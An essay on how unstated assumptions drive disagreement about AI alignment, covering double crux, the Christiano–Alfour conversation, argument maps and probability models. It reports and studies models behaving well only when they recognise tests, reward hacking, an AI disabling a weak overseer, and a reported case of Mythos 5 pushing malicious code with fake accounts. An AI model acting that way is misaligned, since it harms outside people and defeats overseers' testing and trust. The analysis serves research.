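# Hidden cruxes and unstated background models in arguments about AI alignment

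## What a crux is and how it can stay hidden

A crux is a belief that a person's conclusion depends on, so if they changed their mind about the belief, they would also change their mind about the conclusion. Some cruxes are never stated in the argument that depends on them, and the person arguing may not be aware of them. These hidden cruxes matter in arguments about AI alignment, where people who accept the same stated premises often reach opposite conclusions.

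The alignment problem is how to make AI systems reliably act as people intend. The British government's AI Security Institute includes in this respecting the limits people set for those systems (AISI, 2026). Alignment is hard because developers mostly see how a model behaves in training and testing, and have to infer from that what it will do in new situations with less supervision. Some researchers expect ordinary engineering to solve the problem, while others think failure could end in human extinction.

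### Cruxes, double cruxes and background models

"Crux" in this sense comes from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning at workshops. *Double-Crux*, an entry on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI, gives the example of two people who disagree about whether a lake is safe to swim in. One believes the lake has no crocodiles and the other believes it does, and either would change their mind about swimming if persuaded they were wrong about the crocodiles. Whether the lake has crocodiles is therefore a double crux, meaning a crux that both people share but hold opposite views on.

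CFAR gives a more formal version. Call the disputed claim A. A double crux is a second claim B that the two people also disagree about, where the one who believes A would drop it on learning that B is false, and the one who denies A would accept it on learning that B is true. Both therefore accept "if B, then A" and "if not B, then not A". Strictly speaking, this makes A and B equivalent given everything else the two agree on, so it can look as if they have gained nothing. The gain is practical, because B should be more concrete than A and easier to check. In CFAR's example, A is the claim that middle school students should wear uniforms, and B is the claim that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor students to judge one another by their clothes. (CFAR uses the name "double crux" for its method of looking for such claims, too.)

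A belief often doesn't depend on a single crux. CFAR acknowledges that someone might have eight co-cruxes, any five of which would be enough to support the conclusion. None of the eight is then a crux in the strict sense, so it makes more sense to ask how much each would change the person's view, which forecasters have tried to measure.

Individual cruxes rest on a background model, a largely unstated picture of how some part of the world works, from which many of a person's particular judgements follow. *Double Crux*, a handbook chapter by former CFAR instructor Sabien, treats most disagreements as clashes between the outputs of two models. Each person starts from base assumptions about the world, applies their own habits of analysis, and arrives at conclusions, which are usually the only part they state. People who share a conclusion about AI risk usually share much of a background model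 as well, so within their camp they have little reason to spell out the shared part.

Sabien also describes how a hidden crux can come to light. Suppose someone favours school dress codes because they think dress codes reduce distraction and soften class differences, and then sees clear evidence that they do neither. The person may change their mind, or may find that they still favour dress codes and had other reasons they had never stated.

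### Why people leave premises out

Logicians have long called an argument with unstated premises an enthymeme. *Enthymemes* (2006), a conference paper, quotes an encyclopedia that defines it as an argument that is invalid when taken literally but becomes valid once the reader adds premises that seemed too obvious to state.

*An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) discusses an argument that a college teacher will have to pass every student, because students who fail will drop out and the college's board does not want to lose their fees. The conclusion follows only if the board will act to prevent the failures and the teacher has to obey. Whoever made the argument plausibly thought both premises were too obvious to state. But a reader who has taught somewhere with strong protections for academic staff may think the second one is false, in which case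 the argument fails even though no one has disputed its stated premises.

Speakers sometimes omit a premise only because it seems obvious, and they can usually state it when a listener asks. Premises that the speaker has never noticed are harder to uncover. *The Problem of Missing Premises*, a philosopher's chapter on how to reconstruct arguments, takes an example from Stephen Toulmin and June Goodfield. They asked a colleague how he would have talked Voltaire out of trying to weigh fire, and he said he would have told Voltaire to use his common sense. The colleague thought it obvious that fire is not a substance, but that view owes a good deal to the later work of the chemist Lavoisier, which the colleague had absorbed so completely that he no longer recognized it as a theory.

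Some experimental evidence suggests that people mean different things by ordinary words without realizing it. *Dimensions of Disagreement*, a 2023 draft by the cognitive scientists Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues, describes a study in which Marti and colleagues collected people's judgements about the similarity and features of common animals and politicians. The results suggested that the population holds between 10 and 30 variants of even simple concepts. Participants wrongly believed that other people meant the same thing they did. The same problem probably affects words like "safe" and "goal" at least as much as the names of animals.

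People who argue to win also have a reason to hide the premise their belief rests on, since an opponent who knows it will attack it. Sabien gives the example of burying the true crux in a list of eleven supporting points, perhaps unintentionally, so that the other side wastes its time on the rest. An Effective Altruism Forum entry by Pablo describes the same pattern in critics, who would often still reject a view after their objection had been completely answered, so the objection was never their "true rejection". It is unclear how common this is. Sabien calls the account behind double crux preliminary and notes that it has not been formally studied.

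Filling a gap in someone's argument is risky because the listener may supply a premise the speaker didn't have in mind. Suppose someone argues, "The model passed every safety test, so it is safe to release." The listener could add "if it passed every safety test, it is safe to release", which makes the argument valid but only repeats it. Another option is "any AI that behaves well in testing behaves well in use", which adds real content but is much broader than anything the speaker said and much easier to attack. A third is "an unsafe model would probably have failed at least one test", which makes the argument reasonable without guaranteeing its conclusion. The speaker's words don't settle which of these they meant. *The Problem of Missing Premises* argues that a critic can always complete an argument in indefinitely many ways, so refuting one completion does not refute the original.

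"Steelmanning" an opponent's argument, or rebuilding it in its strongest form, does not necessarily reveal their crux, because the result can be clear and cogent but not what they believe. A proposed hidden crux is therefore a guess about what someone else believes, and it needs to be checked by finding out whether they would change their conclusion if they changed their view of the proposed crux.

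### Agreement that hides a disagreement

A missing premise is a single sentence, but two people may differ in their whole picture of how something works. They can then disagree deeply while giving the same answers. *Dimensions of Disagreement* (Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two quantities in this kind of disagreement.

Divergence is the distance between two people's degrees of belief in one claim. If Galileo's probability that the Sun is the centre of the universe is P_G and Pope Urban VIII's is P_U, their divergence on that claim is |P_G − P_U|, which was presumably close to its maximum. Misalignment of representations is a difference between the models that produce those beliefs (this is unrelated to AI misalignment). Psychologists usually estimate it by asking people to rate how similar pairs of things are and then comparing the patterns of ratings.

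People with very different models of the world can make similar predictions. Early Earth-centred and Sun-centred astronomy described very different universes but made similar predictions about where the planets would appear in the sky. If someone had asked Galileo and the Pope only about observations from Earth, such as the chance of an eclipse on a given date, the two men would have given nearly the same answers and appeared to agree about the solar system.

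Oktar and colleagues argue that showing both sides of a disagreement the same evidence can fail to resolve it, or even make it worse, when their underlying models differ. For example, stars look the same size all year round. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre took this as confirmation, since a central Earth would stay the same distance from the stars. Those who put the Sun at the centre also took it as confirmation, because they thought the stars were too far away for the Earth's movement to make a visible difference. Most observations of stars could not distinguish the two theories, though the cycles of Venus could. Evidence can also push people in opposite directions without either being irrational. If one person thinks a source tends to tell the truth and another thinks it tends to mislead, everything the source says will drive them further apart.

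In a recent case from AI safety, two assessments reached the same conclusion for different reasons. *Risk Report* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models was low. It claims, among other things, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the company's alignment assessment makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for the evaluation group METR, also judged the risk low as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. The two assessments differ little on the overall risk from these models, but they might differ a lot on a more capable one.

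### An invented example: passing every test

The same thing can happen with a single number. Suppose Ruth and Omar each give a new AI model a 50% chance of being safe. The developer runs a set of safety tests, and the model passes all of them. Ruth and Omar both see the results and accept that a safe model would certainly pass.

Ruth and Omar assume different chances that an unsafe model would get through the whole set of tests, but neither mentions a figure. Ruth assumes 5%, because she thinks bad tendencies usually show up somewhere. Omar assumes 90%, because he worries about scheming, where an AI behaves well in testing to gain the means to pursue other goals later, and he thinks an unsafe model would usually recognise the tests.

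Write q for the chance that an unsafe model passes. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives:

P(safe, given a pass) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × q)

For Ruth that is 0.5 / 0.525, or 95%. For Omar it is 0.5 / 0.95, or 53%. Both could write out their argument in exactly the same words: "I was undecided, a safe model would pass, this one passed, so I am now more confident." Their conclusions differ only because they assume different pass rates for an unsafe model, which neither states. A survey taken before the tests would have recorded perfect agreement between them, since both started at 50%.

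More testing would change Omar's mind only slowly. A second, independent set of tests would take Ruth to 99.8% and Omar to 55%, and Omar would need 28 independent sets to reach 95%. He would probably not treat the sets as independent, since a model that recognised the first as a test would likely recognise the next. A clean result might even make a third person less confident that the model is safe. If Lena thinks that safe models make honest mistakes and pass only 80% of the time, while schemers are careful and pass 99% of the time, a clean result takes her from 50% to 45%.

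Ruth and Omar can make the disagreement explicit by putting a number on it. Suppose both would release the model if they were at least 90% confident it was safe. The formula then requires q to be no more than one in nine. "An unsafe model would pass these tests at most one time in nine" is a double crux in CFAR's full sense, because Ruth believes it, Omar denies it, and either would change their mind about release if they changed their mind about this. Researchers could also study this claim, for instance by making models unsafe on purpose and counting how many pass. Omar might reply that such models are a poor guide to models that turn out unsafe by accident, which would be a new but narrower crux.

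Anthropic and AISI have had a version of this argument. In July 2026 AISI discovered that models in its cybersecurity evaluations had acted against real people outside the tests. In the worst case, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Newer models behaved better, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of being evaluated.

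Nobody has a good estimate of q for current models. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the alignment benchmarks that companies report. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that in 43% of transcripts from an automated audit of a later model, Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internals linked a concrete choice it made to its treating the situation as a test. Anthropic, cheema argues, gave little or no estimate of the size or even the direction of the effect on behaviour. A figure like 43% makes Ruth's 5% harder to take for granted, but it does not establish Omar's 90%, since a model can notice a test and make some choice differently without concealing anything dangerous.

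Finding the assumption that separates Ruth from Omar took a few lines of arithmetic, and an AI system could do the same for many arguments at once. It could also write a case for release, aimed at readers like Ruth, in which every sentence is true but the 5% is never mentioned. AI systems already contribute to these arguments. Anthropic's risk report, for example, includes a section in which its model Claude reviews the company's risk assessment. It is unclear whether AI systems will reveal assumptions like Ruth's or exploit them to persuade readers as they write more of the arguments people read about AI risk.

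## How double crux works and what happens when alignment researchers try it

Ruth and Omar's crux was easy to find because the example gave their probabilities. In a real argument, people have to find the crux by talking, and double crux is a method for doing that. Duncan Sabien described it in a LessWrong post in January 2017, when it was one of CFAR's newer techniques.

### The five steps

Two people begin by finding a disagreement. They may hold opposite views or just differ in confidence, as when one thinks a claim is 60% likely and the other 90%.

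They then operationalize it, which means restating it as a question whose answer someone could observe. For example, whether a person should be more outgoing is too vague to settle, so Sabien suggests asking whether the person should have said hello to Steve in the office yesterday morning. Sometimes this step ends the argument by showing that the two people were only using a word differently. Sabien retells a story from the CIA in the 1950s, where Sherman Kent's analysts had all agreed to write "serious possibility" in a report but meant probabilities ranging from 20% to 80%.

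The third step is to look for a double crux. Each person lists their own cruxes before hearing the other's, and then they compare lists. Sabien doesn't take the Steve example this far, but it might continue like this. Tom walked past Steve because he thought Steve was busy and wouldn't want to talk. Maya thinks Steve felt snubbed. Tom would admit he was wrong if he learned that Steve had felt snubbed, and Maya would drop her complaint if she learned that he hadn't. Whether Steve felt snubbed is therefore a double crux, and they can settle it by asking him.

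Before they do, they should check that the answer would change both their minds. Sabien calls this step "resonating". If Maya imagines hearing that Steve never noticed, she may find that she still thinks Tom was rude. In that case Steve's feelings weren't her crux, and she may believe that people in an office should greet each other whether or not anyone minds. Finally, the pair repeat the process on the new claim, or on the crux itself, until they reach something they can look up or test.

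Sabien counts finding a double crux as success, even if the two people still disagree about whether the crux is true. To find one, each of them has to take seriously that they might be wrong and believe that the question has a right answer. Dan, who works at CFAR, expects double crux to be most useful when people are going to act on the answer and neither has a detailed model of their own reasoning yet. One of Dan's examples is a pair of co-founders deciding whether their startup should put most of its effort into improving its product.

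CFAR acknowledged in the 2017 post that its instructions were weakest on how to find cruxes, which still involved "some form of magic". Some people can name their cruxes easily, but others soon feel that their position can't be broken down any further. Sabien suggests that they predict what would happen if they got their way, since people can often describe the better world they expect even when they can't say why they expect it.

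### Tyre's refinements

Eli Tyre, who has taught double crux more than anyone else at CFAR, does not recommend following the five steps in order. In *Some things I think about Double Crux and related topics*, Tyre writes that people usually find a double crux when one person makes a point and the other checks whether it would change their mind, and rarely by comparing lists.

Tyre's *The Basic Double Crux pattern* divides double crux into four moves for a facilitator and illustrates them with a deliberately silly example. Barbra thinks nobody should drink tea, because it causes cancer. The facilitator repeats this back to check their understanding, then asks whether she would be fine with tea if it didn't cause cancer. She says yes, so the claim that tea causes cancer is a crux for her. The facilitator then asks Alex, who loves tea, whether the claim is true. Alex says no, but would turn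 against tea if it were, so the claim is a double crux. In real conversations, each move can take fifteen minutes, because people tend to talk around their point at length before anyone can put it in a sentence.

Tyre believes that most disagreements contain an implicit double crux, though it can be hard to identify. Some cruxes are conjunctive, meaning that a person would change their conclusion only if they changed their mind about two beliefs together. Suppose someone thinks a company can safely release a model because its training probably made it honest and monitoring would probably catch it if it wasn't. If either reason is enough for them, they will give up the conclusion only when they lose both. A facilitator who asks about each reason separately will hear that it isn't a crux, and could easily conclude that neither matters, even though the person's conclusion depends entirely on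 the two together.

A common objection is that many beliefs rest on lots of small considerations, none of which is a crux. This seems plausible for beliefs about AI risk, which might draw on anything from the history of other technologies to a hunch about how neural networks learn. Tyre replies that if Alice and Bob disagree strongly about something that depends on 50 factors, it would be a strange coincidence for most of the factors to point one way for Alice and the other way for Bob. If Alice and Bob each judged every factor by tossing a coin, the chance that at least 35 would point one way for Alice and at least 35 the other way for Bob would be about 1 in 46,000. Each person's judgements probably have a common cause, which Tyre calls the "generating belief" and treats as the real crux.

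This reply is fairly convincing for strong disagreements, but it also suggests that the crux will be hard to find. A belief that shapes how someone reads 50 separate considerations is a large part of a background model, and people are usually better at listing considerations than at describing the model behind them. The reply is weaker for mild disagreements. If Alice is at 60% and Bob is at 40%, small, unrelated differences could easily explain the gap. Tyre sometimes handles these cases by writing down every consideration and going through them one at a time. This takes a firm facilitator, because people keep jumping to the consideration they are most worried about.

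One way to check whether a claim is a crux in the strict sense is to compare two probabilities. If someone thinks A can't be true unless B is, they can't consistently be more confident in A than in B. So someone who is 90% sure that advanced AI will be dangerous, but only 60% sure of the claim they call their crux, must have other reasons for thinking AI is dangerous. The same is true if rejecting the crux would only lower their confidence to 50%, because their current confidence could then be at most 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 80%.

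### Whether the method works

Nobody appears to have published a controlled test of double crux. *Testing the Efficacy of Disagreement Resolution Techniques* is a detailed plan for one. Participants who had never heard of double crux would assign probabilities to the answers to multiple-choice questions, including physics puzzles and political predictions. The experimenter would pair up people who disagreed and have them talk for at least 30 minutes, then ask for their probabilities again and pay them for accuracy. Someone who went from 20% to 50% on the correct answer would score two bits of evidence, because their odds would have risen fourfold, from 1:4 to 1:1. Moving away from the correct answer would give a negative score.

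The plan has three groups of at least 30 people each. One would get no special instructions, another would learn part of the double crux technique from an online module, and the third would get only general advice, such as to treat the other person as a partner and ask a lot of questions. The third group matters because double crux includes good habits that might help without any search for cruxes. Tyre half agrees with people who say that these habits are the important part, but thinks that following a chain of double cruxes to the bottom has value of its own.

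No results from this experiment seem to have appeared, so the case for double crux rests mostly on the experience of people who teach and use it. Their successes could be due to the good habits, or to the kind of person who signs up for a reasoning workshop. Their failures aren't decisive either, because they may not have learned the skill well. Tyre doubts that most participants learn it from CFAR's roughly one-hour class, and estimates that teaching the basics one-on-one takes about three hours.

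### Christiano and Alfour look for their cruxes

In December 2022, the alignment researchers Paul Christiano, of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), and Gabriel Alfour, of the AI company Conjecture, spent a couple of hours looking for their cruxes in a written discussion. They did not follow CFAR's steps for double crux, but a moderator, Miotti, was there to help. Conjecture published the transcript in February 2023, with Alfour appearing as "GA".

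Christiano said at the start that he didn't really know why Alfour was so pessimistic. One of Alfour's main reasons was that alignment research has poor feedback loops, so researchers have no good way to tell whether their methods are working. He thought this was because the field's central concepts, such as "intelligence" and "alignment", are too big and abstract to experiment on directly. He also thought people are bad at breaking such concepts into smaller parts without a lot of quantitative feedback, and gave psychology and philosophy as examples. Finally, he expected AI systems to go through "phase shifts", in which they start to represent knowledge or values in a qualitatively different way. He thought these shifts would probably come when a system moved from the lab into the world, and would break methods that had worked in the lab.

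Christiano thought researchers could almost certainly study reward hacking in the lab before it became dangerous. (Reward hacking is when an AI gets a high score in a way its designers didn't intend.) He expected they could measure whether a fix was working, in a way that should carry over to an attempted AI takeover. He was less sure about scheming, which the two men called deceptive alignment, but he put the chance of studying it the same way above 50% if it turned out to be a real problem. He described an experiment in which a deliberately weak overseer corrects an AI whenever it cheats. If the AI behaved well until it was smart enough to incapacitate the overseer, and then did so on its first attempt, he thought the leading AI companies would take notice. Alfour expected people to dismiss the result because it came from a lab.

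Christiano did think such an experiment could mislead. Language models learn from human-written text, and often from human ratings, so they may behave well under any oversight humans could provide and fail only beyond that level. An experiment with artificially weak overseers would not reveal this problem.

Their disagreement rested on different assumptions about generalization, which neither man stated as a premise. Christiano seems to have assumed that what researchers learn from weaker systems will hold for stronger ones unless something specific gets in the way. He kept asking Alfour what that would be and why it would show up too late to study. Alfour started from nearly the opposite view. He thought researchers could learn little about how a system would behave in real life from its good behaviour in familiar conditions, at least until they had one that could learn new things and act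 in the world. Christiano found a worry without a mechanism hard even to discuss, while Alfour saw the missing mechanism as part of the problem, since he thought people were bad at predicting such changes in behaviour.

Christiano and Alfour made more progress on a concrete case. Christiano described training an AI to make plans by having humans grade its decisions with help from a supervisor AI. Alfour imagined a supervisor that could judge plans up to a day ahead. In his scenario, the planner then learned to plan years ahead and proposed something terrible, which the supervisor approved. Christiano asked how the planner had learned to do this, because he thought the supervisor could learn the same way. In his simplest version, the two were parts of one neural network and saw the same data, including the results of anything the planner tried.

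Alfour then raised a different worry, that the planner might rely more and more on notes, tools and other things outside the network, until most of the important thinking happened in a larger system that nobody had aligned. He compared this to the way language, writing and markets had changed what humans pursue. Christiano replied that AI would speed up the solution as well as the problem, and that Alfour would need to show that AI systems would change in ways they were trying to avoid, without getting similarly better at preventing it. Alfour agreed and, with 30 minutes left, said this felt like a crux he wanted to explore.

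By then, Christiano and Alfour had narrowed a broad dispute about feedback loops to a specific question about these larger systems. Christiano accepted that even a network with pencil and paper could, in principle, think in ways the network alone could not. He also broadly agreed that the main technical methods they had discussed, including interpretability (studying a model's internal workings), would not help with the risk Alfour had in mind. Alfour confirmed Christiano's summary of the crux.

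It was clearly important to Alfour's view, but it may not have been a double crux. Christiano also believed that aligned AI systems would be better than humans at handling such problems by the time those problems became severe. He could have changed his mind about how soon larger systems would drift and still been fairly optimistic, so his crux looks conjunctive. Nobody asked Alfour whether he would become optimistic if he were wrong about larger systems, and he had other reasons for pessimism, including a race between AI companies.

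The discussion left other disagreements unresolved. Christiano asked whether Alfour's doubts about lab research applied to reward hacking or only to scheming. Miotti repeated the question, but Alfour never answered it. Christiano also predicted that 5–50% of investment would go to alignment, while Alfour said 1–5%. Christiano suspected that they differed about what counts as alignment work, and Alfour agreed, so the figures weren't estimates of the same thing. At the end, Christiano preferred not to pursue the unresolved points, since many of them depended on the main crux.

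### Where the search stalls

Double crux depends on people reporting their own premises, and they can't report one they haven't noticed. Tyre's remedy is to ask the person about many hypothetical cases and infer the hidden rule from their answers. This works less well if the person won't entertain the hypothetical. A commenter on *The Basic Double Crux pattern* gives the example of asking someone to imagine that vaccines did cause autism, and being told only that vaccines don't cause it. Tyre thinks a skilled facilitator can often get past this, but knows of no good method for psychological blind spots.

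Sometimes a person can sense the underlying difference but can't state it as a claim. In late 2021 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) hosted written conversations between Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, and several other researchers. One participant wrote in *late 2021 miri conversations ama discussion* that different attitudes towards high-level abstractions had held back their discussion, and that these were "hard to pin down (let alone resolve)". The participant did not expect more debate to help much, and proposed trying to inhabit Yudkowsky's worldview deeply enough to rederive his conclusions, which might lead to clearer cruxes.

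A pair may also find a crux and get no closer to agreement. Someone who practised the method with Tyre had been arguing about whether advertising is bad overall, and the crux turned out to be how bad its bad parts are. This met the definition but mostly restated the disagreement. Similarly, Christiano and Alfour began by disagreeing about whether alignment methods that work in the lab would work in the world, and ended up disagreeing about whether a network that is aligned on its own would stay safe inside a larger system. The new question is more specific, but it is still about generalization, and they would probably bring the same starting assumptions to it.

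They also could not test it, because the systems it concerned did not exist in 2022. More capable models have helped only partly, since Anthropic and AISI still disagree about why the models after Mythos 5 behaved better.

Limited time and publicity make this harder. Tyre prefers to set aside at least four hours for a difficult conversation, about twice what Christiano and Alfour had. Tyre also points out that publicly admitting a claim is a crux can sound like endorsing it. Researchers at AI companies also have to consider their employers. Conjecture held another discussion in the same series with an OpenAI researcher, but did not publish it because OpenAI strongly advised its employee against publication.

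### What a facilitator could add

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, in *Better debates*, proposes giving much of this work to people other than the debaters. One or two facilitators would point out when the debaters use a word differently, rely on background assumptions they don't share, or avoid a question. They would also check whether the claim under discussion is a crux for either side. Support staff would look up facts and keep a map of the argument on a screen. The debaters would meet several times, so that they could gather data between meetings or practise stating the other's view well enough that the other would accept it.

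Some of this would probably have helped Christiano and Alfour. A facilitator could have returned to the unanswered question about reward hacking, and a second meeting could have started from the crux they had just found. But perhaps no one would have flagged the difference in their assumptions about generalization. A facilitator who shares an assumption will find it difficult to notice, and one who knows enough about alignment to follow the conversation may well belong to one of the camps.

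Benson-Tilsen describes the list as armchair speculation and recommends experiments to find out what works. The experiments would start with concrete questions that data can settle, such as whether a particular supplement is worth taking, and move on to AI policy only once the support proved useful.

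## How alignment arguments have been mapped and what the maps leave unstated

Several researchers have tried to draw the alignment debate as a diagram, so that anyone can see where their view differs from someone else's. A double crux conversation, by contrast, involves two people, and what they find usually stays in a transcript that few others read.

Most sciences get by without a deliberate effort to write down their assumptions, because when two theories predict different results, someone runs the experiment. *Disagreements about Alignment* argues that alignment researchers can't count on experiments because, like Christiano and Alfour, they disagree about systems they can't yet test. Progress within a research agenda therefore doesn't show that its foundations are sound, and researchers need to write down the assumptions behind each agenda.

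A map of an argument has a box for each hypothesis, worded as a question, and arrows from each answer to whatever it supports. A map for Ruth and Omar would need only one question, "Would an unsafe model usually fail these tests?", with a "yes" arrow to releasing the model and a "no" arrow to holding it back. On a larger map, a person's position is the path they take by answering each question. If two people's paths first diverge at a particular box, that box may be their crux.

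### Cottier and Shah's diagram

Cottier and Shah (2019), in *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*, drew the diagram that later projects built on. They wanted to show which hypotheses lead people to favour one argument about AI risk over another. Their notes list fifteen, and the diagram connects these to problems, catastrophe scenarios and approaches to research. By AGI (artificial general intelligence) they mean a system that at least matches any human at almost all economically relevant cognitive tasks. The central hypotheses are:

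| Box | Question |
|---|---|
| Agentive AGI | Is the first AGI best thought of as a single agent pursuing goals without limit? |
| Incentive for agentive AGI | Do such agents have a worthwhile advantage over other very capable systems? |
| Incidental agentive AGI | Will such agents develop by accident from something else that people or AIs build? |
| Convergent rationality | Does any sufficiently capable AI come to act as a rational agent? |
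| Mesa-optimisation | Will optimization produce powerful new optimizers, as natural selection produced humans? |
| Discontinuity | Will capabilities jump suddenly on the way to AGI, or after it? |
| ML scales to AGI | Can current machine learning reach human level without fundamental changes? |
| Deep insights needed | Does aligned AI require a much deeper understanding of intelligence? |
| Broad basin for corrigibility | Will an AI that tries to help its overseer tend to correct its own errors in alignment? |
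| Inconspicuous failure | Will a catastrophic failure be overwhelmingly hard to recognise or anticipate? |
| Creeping failure | Could small problems build up to a catastrophe as AI gradually gains influence? |

The diagram has arrows for "defer" as well as "yes" and "no". Some people defer on the first question because they think the concept of agency is still too vague for anyone to answer it.

One path runs from that first question to a research agenda. Suppose Priya expects the first AGI to be a goal-directed agent. She thinks such an agent would look for a way round every safeguard and might deceive its overseers, so a catastrophic failure would be very hard to see coming. She therefore can't rely on noticing and fixing mistakes, and wants something close to a proof that the system is aligned. If she thinks this requires a much deeper understanding of intelligence, the path leads her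 to foundational research to clear up basic confusions about what intelligence and agency are. Cottier and Shah associate the worry about inconspicuous failure mostly with MIRI.

Someone who answers "no" to the first question might expect AI to arrive as many specialised services. Failures would then probably be easier to notice, and correcting course along the way would make more sense.

The diagram can distinguish researchers who reach the same conclusion for different reasons. One might choose foundational work because they doubt that machine learning will scale to AGI, and another because they think alignment needs deep insights either way. The progress of machine learning since 2019 should have made the first researcher reconsider, but not the second. The diagram also shows which assumptions an approach depends on. Researchers who plan to make AI corrigible by trial and error need capabilities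 to grow without sudden jumps, because a jump would leave them too few trials. They could easily describe their experiments without mentioning that assumption.

The arrows have unstated premises too. Cottier and Shah meant them as soft relations, not logical implications, and warned that readers might disagree with the reasoning written beside them. A few months after Cottier drew an arrow from agentive AI to humans being economically outcompeted, a reader asked why it was there, and Cottier was no longer certain. Cottier's best reconstruction was that AI systems competing with humans are to some extent optimizing against them, and that goal-directedness would make this worse.

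### What the diagram leaves out

Cottier and Shah omitted some premises that they considered important but apparently uncontroversial within the AI safety community. These included orthogonality, the claim that any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, and complexity of value, the claim that no simple rule captures what people care about. They also omitted the assumption that people will use AI where a failure could be catastrophic, and Goodhart's Curse, roughly the claim that a powerful optimizer given an imperfect measure of what people want will tend to find the cases where the measure is wrong.

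An outsider is likely to dispute these premises. Suppose Marcus, an engineer who has never worked on AI safety, thinks that any system clever enough to outwit its overseers would also understand what they wanted and have no reason to do anything else. He rejects orthogonality, but the diagram has no box for it. He agrees with Priya that the first AGI will be an agent, so their answers first differ on the question about inconspicuous failure, where he says "no". Priya would conclude from the map that they disagree about whether people could detect a dangerous AI, and she might show him evidence that models can hide what they are doing. This probably wouldn't persuade him, because he doesn't expect the AI to have anything to hide.

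The omissions follow from how Cottier and Shah chose their hypotheses. They included an idea only if it was closely connected to the problem of AI optimizing against humans and someone had explained it well enough for them to find it plausible. These criteria are reasonable for a map meant to help alignment researchers talk to one another, but they exclude many of the reasons people have for not worrying.

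Shah's diagram also left out a premise that divides researchers and underlies part of Shah's own optimism. A commenter pointed out that Shah expected AI developers to fix safety problems properly, because extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else, while many people at MIRI would probably expect them to patch the symptoms. Cottier agreed that this was a crux. Someone noted in another comment that the diagram also omitted how soon AGI would arrive.

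Cottier replied that they had chosen the scope partly out of personal interest and meant the diagram as a starting point, and also mentioned a "clutter budget" for arrows. That is a fair defence, because nobody could read a map that contained every premise. But mappers who have to leave something out will find it easiest to drop the premises that nobody around them disputes.

### Putting numbers in the boxes

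Cottier and others later built a larger map, which *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes. It covers arguments from analogy, routes to human-level AI, the speed of progress, learned optimization, the effects of safety research and ways people could lose control. The team built it in software that can also take probabilities. An arrow from one box to another means that information about the first changes the estimate for the second, whether or not the first causes the second.

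A small example with invented numbers shows how probabilities pass through such a map. Suppose Priya gives a 60% chance that the first AGI is an agent. She thinks failure would be inconspicuous with 50% probability if it is, and 10% if it isn't. Then:

P(inconspicuous failure) = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 34%

If she puts the chance of catastrophe at 40% when failure is inconspicuous and 5% otherwise, the next box gives:

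P(catastrophe) = 0.34 × 0.4 + 0.66 × 0.05 = 17%

Priya can see which of her assumptions matter most. Lowering the chance of an agent from 60% to 20% would only reduce her answer to 11%, whereas raising the 40% to 80% would increase it to 31%. If she and a colleague disagreed about both numbers, they should probably discuss the second first. If people are unsure of their inputs, the software can pick a random value for each from a plausible range, calculate the result, and repeat this many times to get a range of answers.

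The MTAIR team spent most of its early effort on the map itself. *A model based approach to AI existential risk* (2023), a follow-up from the same project, applies real estimates to a simpler argument by the researcher Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith divides the risk into six steps: people become able to build AI that can plan and understand its strategic situation, they have an incentive to build it, aligning it is hard, it causes serious damage, it disempowers humanity, and this is an existential catastrophe. The probability of each step assumes that the earlier ones hold, so multiplying all six gives the overall risk.

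Carlsmith's own estimate was 5%. The median among the safety researchers who reviewed the argument was 9.15%, but their estimates varied widely. A distribution fitted to their answers puts about one expert in ten above 17% and one in twenty above 27%. A few entries in the table are blank because those reviewers were reluctant to accept how Carlsmith divided up the question. The blanks may matter more than the spread, because an average of the estimates can't include a reviewer's objection to the question.

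How an argument is divided into steps can also affect the estimate it produces. In Carlsmith's version, catastrophe happens only if six things all happen. Nate Soares, a pessimist about AI, instead lists things that must all go right for humanity to avoid catastrophe. If both lists had six steps, someone who answered "80%" to every question would get a 26% chance of catastrophe from Carlsmith's and 74% from Soares's. A perfectly consistent person would answer the two sets of questions differently and get the same estimate from both, but few people could check six guesses about failure against six guesses about success.

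Adding uncertainty has a related effect. In the 2023 model, replacing Carlsmith's six estimates with increasingly wide ranges lowered the median risk from 5% to about 0.75%. The median would have risen if the steps had been framed as requirements for survival. These shifts are misleading because the mean risk hardly changes. If the estimates are independent, the mean of their product equals the product of their means, however wide the ranges are.

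The authors think the right framing depends on how someone expects the future to go. It makes sense to list what has to go right if humanity is heading for disaster unless someone intervenes, and what has to go wrong if there are many ways to muddle through. This expectation is part of a person's background model, and it has no box on the map because it determines which map they would draw.

### Whose words are in the boxes

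The MTAIR team recognised that wording was a problem. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* considers asking experts whether mesa-optimizers will emerge. Researchers disagree about what a mesa-optimizer is, so their answers would be about different claims. People who aren't already worried about mesa-optimizers probably couldn't give a useful answer, which would bias the results towards the views of those who are.

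Familiar terms cause similar trouble. Participants in a workshop on the 2023 model compared AGI, "transformative" AI (defined by its effect on the world), and Carlsmith's strategically aware planners. Researchers disagree even about the order in which these will arrive. The participants also found that "alignment is hard" could mean either that at least one such system will be misaligned or that any given system might well be, and some wanted to split that box in the model in two.

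The disagreement over MIRI's foundational research was the hardest to pin down. When the team tried to map the case for that research, they found that people disagreed about what the disagreement was. They wrote up three possible accounts of it, but the discussion that followed didn't settle on one. The team instead used a simpler placeholder with three questions, which were whether the research was possible, how hard it was, and whether it could succeed in time.

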